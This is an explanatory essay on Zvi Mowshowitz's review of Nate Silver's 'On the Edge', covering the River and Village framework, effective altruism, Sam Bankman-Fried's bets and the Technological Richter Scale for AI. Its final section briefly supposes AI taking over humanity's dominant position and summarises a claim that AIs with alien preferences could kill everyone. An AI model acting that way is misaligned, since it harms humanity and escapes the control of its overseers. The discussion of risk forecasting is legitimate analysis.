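# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Nate Silver's "On the Edge": AI risk, effective altruism and the River

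## The book, the review and the idea of the River

Nate Silver's *On the Edge*, published in August 2024, is about people who take calculated risks, many of them for a living, and the way of thinking that Silver believes they share. Silver is an American statistician who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in 2008 and left it in 2023. He also plays poker, and did so professionally between 2004 and 2007. The book starts with casinos, then covers sports betting, venture capital, cryptocurrency and effective altruism, and ends with artificial intelligence.

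A month later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in four long posts. Mowshowitz used to bet on sports professionally, has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and now writes mostly about AI. He and Silver both changed careers because of a 2006 law, in which Congress added restrictions on online gambling to an unrelated port-security bill. Silver's poker games dried up and he turned to election forecasting, while Mowshowitz lost his work in sports betting and went into other kinds of modelling. In "The Fundamentals", the first post of his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz ranks himself second, after Silver, among the people most likely to have written such a book. Silver talked to him for the part on AI but did not quote him. Because Mowshowitz writes for readers who already know much of the material, while Silver wrote for outsiders, the review is largely a running commentary. Mowshowitz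 quotes a passage, usually agrees, and then adds to it or corrects it.

Silver divides the book into two parts, "Gambling" and "Risk", separated by a "halftime" chapter on the habits of successful risk-takers. Mowshowitz regroups the material. "The Fundamentals" covers the introduction, the halftime chapter and general questions about risk, including prediction markets. "The Gamblers" covers poker, sports betting and casinos. "The Business" covers stock trading, Silicon Valley and venture capital, along with crypto and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX. "The Future" covers AI, existential risk, and the effective altruists and rationalists.

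### Expected value and other terms

The book is organized around expected value (EV), the average of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table* gives the example of a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $20 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $20 = $40, so someone who took the bet many times would gain about $40 per flip. Gamblers call a bet with a positive expected value "+EV". The calculation leaves out how much the player can afford to lose. Jim Lynch, a former chief actuary who reviewed the book, complains about risk-takers who harp on expected value and ignore the probability of ruin.

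An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Many rationalists worry about advanced AI.

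### The River and the Village

Silver calls his risk-takers the River. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Silver describes it both as "a sprawling ecosystem of like-minded people", from poker professionals scraping a living at low stakes to venture-capital billionaires, and as a way of thinking. He sorts the traits of these "Riverians" into two clusters. The cognitive cluster is analytical and abstract reasoning (building general models from particular observations) and what he calls decoupling, which means judging a claim apart from its context, including who is making it, where the idea came from and whom it helps. The personality cluster is competitiveness, independence from the consensus and tolerance of risk.

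The Village, the rival camp, consists of people in government, much of the media and parts of academia, with left-of-centre politics that Silver links to the Democratic Party. He would perhaps leave out the more quantitative academic fields, such as economics. Silver told Walt Hickey, in *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, that Villagers decide by consensus, avoid risk and eject people who say the wrong thing. On Silver's account, Villagers think Riverians are naive about politics and blind to their own privileges, while Riverians think Villagers pass off Democratic partisanship as expertise. He finds both complaints mostly true.

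The 2016 presidential election showed the difference. Silver's final forecast gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning. Afterwards some people Silver knew were furious with him, while others were delighted because they had used the forecast to make a winning bet. Silver came to treat people's reaction to the forecast as a test of who belonged to his tribe. Weatherby and Recht (2024) work through the arithmetic in *The Bookmaker*, a hostile review for the magazine The Point. Their example is a bet that gains $500 if Trump wins and loses $100 if he doesn't. At 29 percent, the expected value is 0.29 × $500 − 0.71 × $100, a gain of $74. At 2 percent, roughly the Huffington Post's figure, the same bet loses $88 on average. The break-even point is one chance in six, so at these odds Silver's forecast was a reason to bet on Trump even though it made Hillary Clinton the favourite.

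Silver uses "the River" to mean both a way of thinking and a group of elites, and much of the argument about the book comes from the difference. A claim about how some people think is much easier to defend than a claim about who holds power and why. In the book, the River is a mindset that a small-stakes poker player can have as fully as the investor Peter Thiel, and most Riverians are neither rich nor powerful. But Silver described the River and the Village to Hickey as "two rival groups of elites", each perhaps half a percent of the population.

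### Mowshowitz's verdict, and the Wilderness

Mowshowitz mostly defends the mindset. He writes that every book of this kind needs a "fake framework", a new set of categories that ties together chapters on different subjects and that the author then sees everywhere. But he is convinced that the River is real and includes most of the groups Silver lists. He bases his own definition on what he calls the River Nature: thinking in probabilities and expected value, wanting the most accurate possible model of the world, and taking only the risks that are worth taking. A person who does this by default is a Riverian, and a group that rewards it belongs to the River. This definition does not require much appetite for risk. A Riverian may be somewhat risk-averse, as a cautious actuary might be, provided he accepts that risk is part of life and weighs it.

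Mowshowitz's main amendment is to add groups for people who belong to neither the River nor the Village. Trump, for example, fits neither. He is clearly not a Villager, and although he likes some kinds of risk, he does not think in probabilities. Mowshowitz attributes his interest in casinos to the real-estate business. In Mowshowitz's view, most of Trump's supporters hate the Village but also find the River alien. They distrust markets and people who talk in numbers, and almost none of them look for favourable odds when they visit a casino. Mowshowitz therefore adds a third camp, the Wilderness, for the natural enemies of the Village. He calls the majority the People, who fit none of these three camps and want to go about their business in peace. He distinguishes the Wilderness from the Fort, another reviewer's name for the right-wing counterpart of the Village. The Fort includes Senator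 Ted Cruz and the Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito.

Elon Musk is a harder case because he moved between groups. Mowshowitz treats him as the obvious example of a Riverian who ended up in the Wilderness. In his account, Villagers turn on someone for breaking one of their taboos. The person feels cast out, drifts towards the Village's enemies and finally adopts all their positions, "usually well past the point of sanity".

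Silver gave Hickey an account in which Musk plays a larger role. It begins with Musk's grievance over the Biden administration reportedly leaving Tesla out of electric-vehicle initiatives because its workforce had no union. Musk then found it "naughty" to try out right-wing ideas, and two great contrarian successes had already taught him to trust himself against everyone else. Silver also mentions the ordinary interests, such as lower taxes and weaker unions, that have long made rich businessmen Republican. A year later, in the interview *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (Cowen, 2025), he added that Musk seemed to have a problem with yes-men.

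The two accounts are compatible, but Mowshowitz's leaves more unexplained. Silver guessed in 2024 that a survey of the River would find more Harris voters than Trump voters. If he was right, the Village's hostility is not enough by itself to move a Riverian into the Wilderness, and something about Musk must also explain his move.

### Why Mowshowitz trusts the gambling chapters most

"Gell-Mann amnesia" is the common lapse of noticing that a newspaper is wrong about the subject you know best, then believing the rest of it. Mowshowitz says he had the opposite experience, "reverse Gell-Mann amnesia", with *On the Edge*. He knows poker, sports betting and casinos, and he found no errors in Silver's chapters on them.

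"The Gamblers", the second post of Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, contains an example of the disagreements that remained. Poker has an equilibrium strategy that opponents cannot exploit. It requires a lot of randomising, so the player must sometimes call and sometimes fold with the same hand. Silver told Cowen that he randomises by looking at the tournament clock and bluffing if the number is high. Mowshowitz thinks true randomisation is overrated. In his view, a player needs it only against an opponent who would detect a pattern and could profit from it at least as much as the player profits from the opponent's mistakes. Many opponents have too little data to do that, so he prefers to exploit their errors and keep the equilibrium strategy in reserve. He would use it against Silver if the stakes were high enough.

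Silver and Mowshowitz both know gambling, but they differ in the same way over a remark by the poker player Annie Duke. She told Silver that experienced players can feel the difference between a 52 percent chance and an even one. Mowshowitz knows that feeling from sports betting, where a game priced at 52 instead of 48 is a huge opportunity, but he never got it from poker.

Mowshowitz finds Silver less reliable outside gambling. He thinks Silver accepts too much of what insiders tell visitors about Silicon Valley and venture capital, and credits investors with more of a good gambler's virtues than they have. He found the crypto chapters disappointing. He thinks Silver's history of OpenAI is essentially the version told by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He saw no errors in the technical account of AI, but found the discussion of existential risk abrupt. Another reviewer had accused Silver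 of elementary mistakes outside gambling. Mowshowitz agrees that there are some but considers none of them central.

Silver can check what people tell him about poker against his own years of play, but for OpenAI he has to rely more on interviews. Some of the people he interviewed had a stake in what he concluded.

### Objections to the framework

Mowshowitz is responsible for some of the looseness in the scheme. He repeatedly accuses the Village of living inside "the Hegelian dialectic" but never defines the phrase, which matters because this is his main charge against the Village. Readers of the LessWrong copy noticed. One doubted that even a plurality of Villagers are Hegelians, and added that Hegel, as far as this reader understood him, believed that history guarantees the victory of human freedom, which has little to do with party quarrels. From the way Mowshowitz uses the phrase, he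 seems to mean the habit of treating politics as a fight between exactly two sides, so that anyone who declines to join one must belong to the other. That charge is intelligible, but it owes very little to Hegel.

Silver's critics in the magazines objected to the categories themselves. In The Point, Weatherby and Recht observe that his map leaves out autoworkers, librarians, schoolteachers and farmers. A commenter on Silver's newsletter answered this kind of complaint by saying that Silver probably never meant to classify everybody. Another commenter there made the better point that if Riverians are analytical and competitive and Villagers are neither, two combinations are missing. One is the competitive person who works by charm, like a salesman, and the other is the analytical person who prefers cooperation to large gambles.

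Weatherby and Recht also dispute that Silver is an outsider to the Village, since in their view he owes his success to it. They point out that "the Village" is an old internet term. Eric Alterman, a columnist at *The Nation*, coined it for the centrist Washington establishment, and progressive bloggers took it up in the Bush years. Silver started blogging about elections in 2008 on one of those bloggers' sites, Daily Kos, and his audience was the liberal public he now describes from outside.

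Their most serious objection is about who bears the risk. A casino sets its odds so that it profits in the long run whatever the players do. Weatherby and Recht argue in The Point that the real winners in Silver's world are the owners and bookmakers, and that the River "is the casino itself". Silver concedes much of this. He told Hickey that founders do take risks, since they spend ten years on an idea that will probably fail, but that venture capitalists may not. They spread their money over 15 or 20 such bets a year, and judging by figures that Andreessen Horowitz shared with him, the firm has had good years and great years but never a bad one. Some of the most powerful Riverians, then, owe their success to positions in which other people bear most of the risk. A Kirkus reviewer had the same doubt, writing that the model "begins to fall apart if pushed too far", given how many Riverians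 start with an advantage.

Silver's method makes it difficult to tell how much the mindset contributes to success. He illustrates his thirteen habits of successful risk-takers with people who had succeeded, including an astronaut, an explorer and an inventor. Showing that the habits cause success would also require counting the people who had the same habits and failed. When Hickey raised the general problem of books based only on interviews with winners, Silver called it a fair criticism and pointed to a few losers in his own book, including Bankman-Fried.

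Tolerance of risk may also not be a single trait. Silver writes that researchers disagree about how far some people take more risks in general and how far they do so only in particular areas of life. His favourite example is Ezekiel Emanuel, a Covid adviser to President Biden, who in 2022 avoided eating indoors at restaurants but rode a motorcycle. Silver told Cowen that such inconsistency is pretty normal. If so, nerve at the poker table is weak evidence of nerve elsewhere, and the link between gamblers and venture capitalists has to rest on how they reason, which supports Mowshowitz's narrower definition.

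Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, makes a different criticism in his *Foreign Policy* review, *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places* (Karpf, 2024). In his own summary, the book lacks "any notion of systemic risk", the danger that losses spread through a whole system and reach people who never placed a bet. Karpf grants that the stock market is a kind of gambling with a useful by-product, prices that show what investors think companies are worth. But he thinks producing a more accurate betting line on a Washington Wizards game has effectively no social value. His point shows a limit of expected value as gamblers use it, since the bettor counts only his own gains and losses and a bet can be +EV for him but bad for everyone else. Silver does acknowledge some of the harm, and told Hickey that many of these industries are "quite predatory".

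*Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (2024), a review in National Review, credited Silver with some useful insights but found no theme that unified them. Mowshowitz thinks the River is that theme, because it shows similarities that ordinary categories hide. He agrees with Silver that poker and sports betting are not so different from investing in start-ups, and he would group games of skill with investments almost as readily as with slot machines. He notes that buying a stock option that expires the same day is more like betting on sports than like holding the stock for a month. He also thinks Silver's account of why Silicon Valley resents the Village applies to the whole River. In his view, Riverians care about whether a statement is true, while Villagers care about which side it helps.

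In *The Village and the River*, the writer Richard Hanania (2024) describes Villagers as conformist and risk-averse but also somewhat responsible, and Riverians as more megalomaniacal and likelier "to either accomplish great things or destroy the world". In the River's own terms, the two camps differ in the spread of their results, whatever their averages. That claim can hold even if the border between the camps is blurry and Riverians don't deserve their winnings. Hanania counts rationalists and effective altruists among the Riverians, although many of them are trying to prevent the world's destruction.

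## Effective altruists and rationalists as part of the River

Silver counts effective altruists and rationalists as part of the River, and according to a review in the Washington Examiner he at times calls effective altruism "the most important part" of it. He explained his reasoning to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. He said that effective altruists, like poker players and sports bettors, can judge a question apart from its context, and that they like to put numbers on things that are hard to measure.

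Effective altruists and rationalists fit the competitive side of Silver's description of the River less well. A poker player with a bad model finds out by losing money, but a donor who overrates a charity may never notice the mistake. Silver thinks most effective altruists are intelligent and unselfish. But they have less of their own at stake, so he suspects they learn less about the limits of their models and trust people too easily. In the book he quotes a remark that in 2022 the movement "felt like the world's biggest trust bubble". He believed the remark came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

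Silver also told Wiblin that effective altruists and rationalists are in some ways less alike than people assume. In the book he describes effective altruists as reserved and careful about their public image, and rationalists as more willing to say what they think even if it offends people. Wiblin found the contrast exaggerated but partly real, and defended the caution. He argued that if the most important problems are poverty, factory farming and dangerous technologies, quarrelling publicly about something else damages credibility and achieves little. Silver leaned towards speaking out. He thinks saying something unpopular is often altruistic, especially when many people privately agree and nobody dares to speak first.

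### What Silver accepts

Silver told 80,000 Hours that what he likes most about both movements is that they face up to decisions society has to make anyway. His example is Dakota, a dog that ran into the New York subway shortly before rush hour. The transit authority had to decide whether to stop the F train, one of the city's busiest lines, and chose to stop it. Whether or not anyone calculated it, that decision put a value on the dog's life relative to the delay for thousands of commuters, one of whom might have been an emergency worker on the way to a hospital.

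He would like governments to reason this way more often, within limits set by individual rights. Britain gave out Covid vaccines largely by age, oldest first, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. The American scheme tried to balance several aims, including equity, and Silver thinks it made little sense. Since governments spend far more than charities, he considers the efficiency of public spending a neglected cause. Wiblin had heard almost nothing about civil-service reform from effective altruists, and thought Mowshowitz might be the only one who had discussed it.

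Silver is warier of the numbers, because people present an estimate as a rough guess and later they or others treat it as established. He mentions attempts to value animals by their number of neurons, which would make an elephant worth more than a person. He also expects the easy gains to run out, as they do in gambling. A small error in a bettor's model hardly matters when the bettor's advantage is large, but it can turn a good bet into a losing one when the advantage is small.

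### The objection to impartiality

Silver has not joined the effective altruists mainly because he is uncomfortable with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. He objects most to its rule of impartiality, under which everyone's welfare counts equally, however distant they are. Peter McCluskey (2024), an investor who reviewed *On the Edge* on his blog, usually classifies himself as an effective altruist but shares this discomfort.

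McCluskey summarises the philosopher Peter Singer's case for impartiality. People treat those nearby as more deserving of help than strangers on another continent, and sometimes they cannot explain why. Singer concludes that they have an obligation to stop favouring those nearby. McCluskey thinks this step rests mainly on intuition. He adds that people can accept equal treatment within a small group without accepting it as a universal principle.

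Singer's best-known example is a child drowning in a pond, whom a passer-by could save at the cost of some ruined clothes. Silver offers an opposite case. Think of the ten people who matter most to you. Someone offers to kill them painlessly, and in exchange eleven random people from around the world will live. The objection then runs as follows:

1. If everyone counts equally, saving eleven lives is better than saving ten, whoever the people are.
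2. If the right act is always the one with the best result, you ought to accept the offer.
3. You have no such obligation.
4. So at least one of the two principles is false.

Silver blames impartiality, but the second principle is just as open to doubt. A person could value the eleven strangers as much as his own children and still refuse because he thinks killing is wrong. A fairer test of impartiality would leave out the killing. Suppose two boats are sinking, one with the ten and one with the eleven, and a rescuer can reach only one. Many people would still go to their family, and few would blame them. Silver's objection still holds in this case, but it shows only that people may put those closest to them first in an emergency, not that they may ignore strangers when they decide where to donate.

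Wiblin gave the best reply, which is that effective altruism doesn't need strict impartiality. He thought of the early movement as an attempt to keep only the good part of utilitarianism, which is that it is nice to help people when they gain a great deal and you give up very little. He would add prohibitions on stealing and other terrible acts. The argument needs little impartiality, even on Silver's own figures. Silver guessed that money spent on malaria nets in Africa does something like 100,000 times as much good as a gift to Harvard's endowment. On that guess, a donor who cared a thousand times more about a Harvard student than about a child in Africa would still do a hundred times better by buying nets.

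The reply is weaker when the beneficiaries are people who may live millions of years from now. Some arguments for protecting the distant future depend on how many such people there could be, and a donor who gives each of them very little weight may reject their conclusion. McCluskey cares a bit about these people, but less than he cares about the people in his life. He notes that effective altruists have no consensus on how far to extend their concern, such as whether to include insects.

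Silver agreed with Wiblin's aim in principle but said the movement contains more of Singer's utilitarianism than he would like. McCluskey thinks this misjudges who makes the decisions. He says a few committed utilitarians helped start the movement and then mostly stuck to philosophy, while people who reject pure utilitarianism had more say over where to donate and which charities to create. This second group leans towards what philosophers call a moral parliament, in which several ethical theories each get a share of the votes, and Silver prefers that approach too. McCluskey suspects that he and Silver differ mainly, and perhaps only, in which wing of the movement they look at.

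### Game theory and the size of the movement

Silver considers game theory more important to his book than expected value. A poker player who always bluffs in the same spot will do well only until his opponents notice. Silver advises looking for the equilibrium, the situation after everyone has adapted to everyone else, and he doubts that effective altruism would survive there. In his view, a group that assumes good faith and helps strangers without expecting anything back lets others exploit its money or reputation, and among eight billion people someone eventually will. He compares this with government bailouts, which sooner or later lead some banks to make riskier bets.

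Wiblin replied that the natural remedy would be to draw clearer boundaries and do more for the people inside them, and that he could imagine the criticism this would attract. Silver still thought a movement must be willing to hit back and be somewhat partial to its own side. He conflates generosity to outsiders with trust in insiders. A large donor is in a position to take over the movement, unlike a family that receives a malaria net. Since the donor who did the most damage was an insider, more loyalty within the group could have made things worse. Silver's argument instead supports better checks on the people the movement relies on.

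Game theory also draws Silver towards rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. Wiblin raised the standard difficulty that someone can always add details to a rule until it covers only the case at hand, which amounts to judging single acts again. He could not solve this, but he still thought rule utilitarianism was much better to advocate in practice.

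The two also discussed how much the movement should demand. Silver dislikes Singer's suggestion that donors should feel guilty about a nice dinner and a bottle of French wine, and thinks giving 10 percent of income is a reasonable compromise. McCluskey likewise sees a big difference between being altruistic with a tenth of his income and being altruistic in every decision. At the other extreme, Bankman-Fried hosted a donor dinner at Eleven Madison Park, a famously opulent vegan restaurant in New York. Silver said he could have suggested a restaurant that was as good, a little cheaper and unlikely to attract bad press.

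Silver also thinks effective altruism has too many intellectual influences under one name. He counts six or seven, brought together largely because their followers met in Oxford, in the San Francisco Bay Area or online. They include animal welfare, prediction markets, enthusiasm for faster technological progress and more socialist views. He told 80,000 Hours that the contradictions become harder to ignore as the community grows, and suggested breaking it up as the American government broke up Standard Oil. An American branch and an Oxford branch could compete and meet once a year. He also wondered whether existential risk and ordinary charity should have separate organisations.

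Wiblin largely agreed, saying that as a group grows, its members can no longer tell who is trustworthy and want incompatible things from it. He estimated that about half of the money given under the movement's influence goes to global health and wellbeing and the rest to everything else, including AI and pandemics. He said outsiders cannot tell whether they are dealing with "the poverty people" or "the AI people". He sometimes wishes the camps had separated early on, which might have made them more robust.

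### Mowshowitz on Silver's account

Mowshowitz found this part of the book disappointing after the gambling chapters. He called it "a real outsider attempt" to understand the effective altruists and rationalists. He could see how Silver had reached his conclusions, but believed his own knowledge and arguments were better. He had no complaint about Silver's choice of interviewees, who included Habryka, Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander.

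In "The Fundamentals", Mowshowitz also calls one group's place in the River "less clear", without naming the group. His own definition of the River doesn't obviously exclude effective altruists or rationalists. Silicon Valley is the only part of the River he criticises in that post for caring too little about literal truth.

Mowshowitz's more definite criticism is his worry that the book makes Bankman-Fried look more central to the River, and especially to effective altruism, than he was, although he understands why Silver used his interviews with Bankman-Fried once he had them. The criticism is stronger about Bankman-Fried's influence on ideas than about his funding, because Silver names him and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the movement's major funders. In *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, a hostile account, Morris reports that $5 million also went to the rationalists'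 Center for Applied Rationality. Morris also cites trial testimony by the accounting professor Peter Easton that FTX's donations consistently came at least partly from money it was holding for customers.

Alexander and others have asked who could have known that Bankman-Fried was such an exceptional fraud. Silver answers that people who specialise in assessing risk should have assessed the risks inside their own movement. Former colleagues at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, were unhappy with him, and he talked openly about accepting ruin. McCluskey also points to the millions Bankman-Fried spent on Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress. Silver thinks the spending looked so strange and annoying that it caused Flynn's defeat. But these were signs of recklessness rather than fraud, and Silver himself saw no advance warning of the crimes.

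### Whether Bankman-Fried's bets discredit expected value

Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would press a button with an even chance of destroying the world, and keep pressing it, if the other outcome made the world slightly more than twice as good. Suppose a win multiplies the world's value by 2.1. One press then has an expected value of 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 worlds, a gain of 5 percent. After ten presses, the expected value is about 1.63 worlds, but the chance that the world still exists is one in 1,024. The expected value is above one only because the world would be worth about 1,668 times as much in the very unlikely case that it survived.

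Professional gamblers avoid this trap by limiting their stakes. Silver told 80,000 Hours that the sensible aim is to maximise expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low, and alluded to the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets. If a bettor wins with probability *p* and gains *b* for each dollar staked, his money grows fastest in the long run when he stakes a fraction *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* of it each time. At odds like the button's, *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.1, the fraction is about 4.5 percent, whereas Bankman-Fried was willing to stake everything.

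Most people get less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer, which is a good reason for caution when the stake is money. Bankman-Fried said this didn't apply to him because he would give his fortune away, so the second $100 billion would do as much good as the first. Wiblin pointed out that extra dollars do less good for a donor too. With $1 billion, Bankman-Fried could already fund much of the work on the relatively niche causes he cared about, and with $10 billion he would struggle to find anything else to fund. A correct calculation of expected value would therefore have favoured caution, and Silver concludes that Bankman-Fried was bad at maximising it.

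The button is a harder case, because the stake is the world. Anyone who thinks that a world twice as good is worth exactly twice as much, and that only the average outcome matters, should press it, so the fault lies in the theory as well as in Bankman-Fried. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing Silver in a podcast episode on his website, Preposterous Universe, mentioned an alternative he had discussed with the philosopher Lara Buchak, that a person may turn down a bet with a good average because its worst outcome is terrible. Utilitarianism by itself doesn't settle the matter, since it is a view about what is valuable, and a utilitarian could also choose to be cautious. Wiblin had taken the button for the kind of thing people say in philosophy seminars. Silver spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, found him consistent about the button, and thinks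 he was fairly serious.

Neither expected value nor the button explains why Bankman-Fried stole customers' money. Wiblin suggested that he may have had the wrong values, and should have treated taking other people's money as a very serious harm. FTX's customers believed their deposits were safe, and they would lose money if his bets failed but gain nothing if the bets succeeded. Strict utilitarianism doesn't absolutely forbid stealing, so it may have made the theft easier to justify, but a utilitarian who honestly counted the customers' losses would have had strong reasons against it.

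Bankman-Fried also made bad bets when only his own future was at stake. Months before the trial, Silver asked him whether he would accept a two-year plea deal, and he said he would have to think about it. He then insisted on testifying, which Silver believes added 10 or 15 years to his sentence. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with him and later quit, told Silver that Bankman-Fried had said prison did not seem so bad, because he could not feel pleasure. Silver suspects that Bankman-Fried has a self-destructive streak.

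In the book, Silver classifies Bankman-Fried as aware of the risks he was taking but not good at taking them. McCluskey finds that too simple. He thinks Bankman-Fried was mostly competent and mostly knew what he was doing, but that his early successes made him extremely overconfident, and that he especially underestimated the chance that he was wrong. Silver described the same problem to Wiblin as "winners' tilt", a poker player's tendency to play worse after a winning streak because he no longer believes he can lose.

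## The Technological Richter Scale and what people disagree about

About four-fifths of the way through *On the Edge*, Silver introduces the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) for comparing AI with earlier inventions. He named it after the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter created in 1935. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, a post published before the four-part review, Mowshowitz goes through the levels and then uses them to sort the arguments about AI risk.

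Like the Richter scale, Silver's scale is logarithmic, so each whole step means ten times the impact and each half step about 3.2 times. On both scales, bigger events are also rarer in the same proportion, with about ten events at level 6 for each one at level 7.

| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone uses but never spreads | A family's better way to brine a chicken |
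| 3 | An idea that leaves an official trace | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention somebody pays for | A product on sale, or rights a company buys |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, with effects beyond its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of a decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
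| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

The tenfold rule fits these descriptions fairly well. If a 6 happens about once a year, a 7 once a decade and an 8 once a century, there should be a 9 every thousand years and a 10 every ten thousand. Silver thinks the 9s can be counted on one or two hands, and the last change he compares to a 10 is humans becoming the dominant species, which he dates to roughly twelve thousand years ago. The rule also implies that one 10 matters as much as all the 9s of the preceding ten thousand years combined.

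The scale has no unit of measurement, so every placement is a judgement. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, among the 7s. Mowshowitz thinks that is absurd, and after polling his readers he moved it down to a low 6 at best, below the microwave oven. They differ by about a factor of ten over a technology that already exists, which is a reason not to rely much on the decimal in anyone's figure for AI. Silver also counts harm that hasn't happened. He puts nuclear weapons among the 9s because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, though he admits they have little obvious effect on daily life in a superpower.

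### Where Silver and Mowshowitz put AI

In 2024 Mowshowitz described a disappointing future in which AI is "only internet big". Models stop improving at about the level he then expected of GPT-5, and people spend years getting the most out of them. He thought even this future guaranteed an 8.0 on the scale, and that lower costs and better tools would raise it to about 8.5. When he asked people on Twitter, only 45 percent agreed that models of that level would be at least as big as the internet.

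He expected any substantial advance beyond that point to take AI into the 9s. He finds it hard to imagine AI stopping there, because a system that good could probably build something smarter than people, or help them build it, which would be a 10.

Silver's book has a chart of how good or bad the outcome might be at each level. Mowshowitz thinks it is too pessimistic about the lower levels. If AI stayed at level 7, he would be at least 90 percent confident of a substantially good result, and at level 8 at least 70 percent confident of an extraordinarily good one. At level 10, they both expect the result to be either very good or very bad. Silver's chart gives even odds, but Mowshowitz thinks the odds are "definitely against us". He believes humanity is still "drawing live", a poker term for a hand that can still win, but much of his hope depends on the possibility that he has misunderstood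 something important.

About a year after the book came out, Silver gave a rough forecast in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He saw a 25 percent chance that AI would astonish everyone fairly soon, a 25 percent chance that it would do so in one to three decades, and a 50 percent chance that it would be more important than the internet or the car but leave human dynamics fundamentally unchanged. He didn't place these outcomes on the scale, but the internet and the car are both 8s, so the last outcome seems to belong in the high 8s or the 9s.

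Few others seem to expect that. McCluskey took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters argued over the chances of catastrophe. In his experience, sceptics expect AI to be at most an 8 this century, worriers expect something like a 10, and almost nobody expects between 8.5 and 9.5 in the next few decades.

### Is the dispute about capability or danger?

Mowshowitz thinks many, perhaps most, disagreements about existential risk from AI are disagreements about how capable AI will become, because the people who aren't worried mostly don't expect it to become that capable. He would like them to say so openly. Someone who expects AI to reach an 8 on the scale, but agrees that a 9 or 10 would be alarming, could then argue with him about the forecast.

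McCluskey offers some support. Silver had written that tournament participants who disagreed about AI risk didn't get along, but McCluskey got on well with his opponents. He found them sane and fairly competent, and thought they disagreed with him only about a few very important factual claims. This is one participant's impression, though, and those claims could include how a powerful AI would behave.

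A little arithmetic separates the two kinds of disagreement. A person's p(doom) can be written as a sum over the levels AI might reach:

p(doom) = Σ P(level) × P(doom given that level)

These numbers are invented for illustration. All three people forecast the same period, and each cell shows the probability of the level multiplied by the risk at that level.

| | Level 8 or lower | Level 9 | Level 10 | p(doom) |
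|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 10% × 1% | 10% × 10% | 80% × 50% | 41.1% |
| Sceptic | 90% × 1% | 8% × 10% | 2% × 50% | 2.7% |
| Optimist | 10% × 0.1% | 10% × 1% | 80% × 2% | 1.7% |

The worrier and the sceptic agree on how dangerous each level would be. Their p(doom) estimates differ by a factor of 15 only because they expect AI to reach different levels, which is the kind of dispute Mowshowitz has in mind. The optimist shares the worrier's forecast but has an even lower p(doom) than the sceptic, because he thinks a level-10 AI would probably treat people well or remain under human control.

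The sceptic and the optimist would both tell a pollster that they aren't worried, but they should react differently to news of rapid AI progress. If AI improved so quickly that the sceptic adopted the worrier's forecast, his p(doom) would rise from 2.7 to 41.1 percent. The optimist already expected the progress, so he would have no reason to change his mind.

The forecast also needs a date. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that his list omitted the argument that transformational AI will come, but not in this century. Someone who believes this may give a very low p(doom) for his own lifetime without having any view on how dangerous a level-10 AI would be.

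Some people dispute the danger itself. Mowshowitz lists more than thirty arguments that AI won't be transformational, and takes a few seriously, such as the idea that progress is near the top of an S-curve and will soon flatten. He also lists thirteen kinds of argument that transformational AI will turn out fine, including that human extinction would be acceptable, that good outcomes will require so little of a powerful AI that it will allow them, and that refuting one particular disaster story shows that all will be well. He rates most of these poorly, but accepts that reasonable people disagree about how hard it is to make AI do what its developers want (alignment).

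One commenter on the post doubted that Mowshowitz could state the views of serious optimists in a way they would accept. The commenter saw no strong default toward a good or bad outcome, arguing that competition might push people to hand everything over to ruthless AIs, but that the same people would have vast amounts of cheap intelligence to help them deal with competition. This objection concerns how dangerous a given level of AI would be, so people can accept it without lowering their forecasts of AI capabilities.

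### Optimists who expect powerful AI

Better evidence comes from people who expect AI to transform the world and still reject the case for doom. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues for this position. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they can hardly think AI will be a minor technology. They also have a commercial interest in rejecting the case for doom.

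The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu also discussed a wait of about three decades for human-level AI. Even the slower forecast would eventually put AI somewhere near the top of Silver's scale.

The essay is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. According to Barnett and colleagues, the book's central claim is that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues make three main objections.

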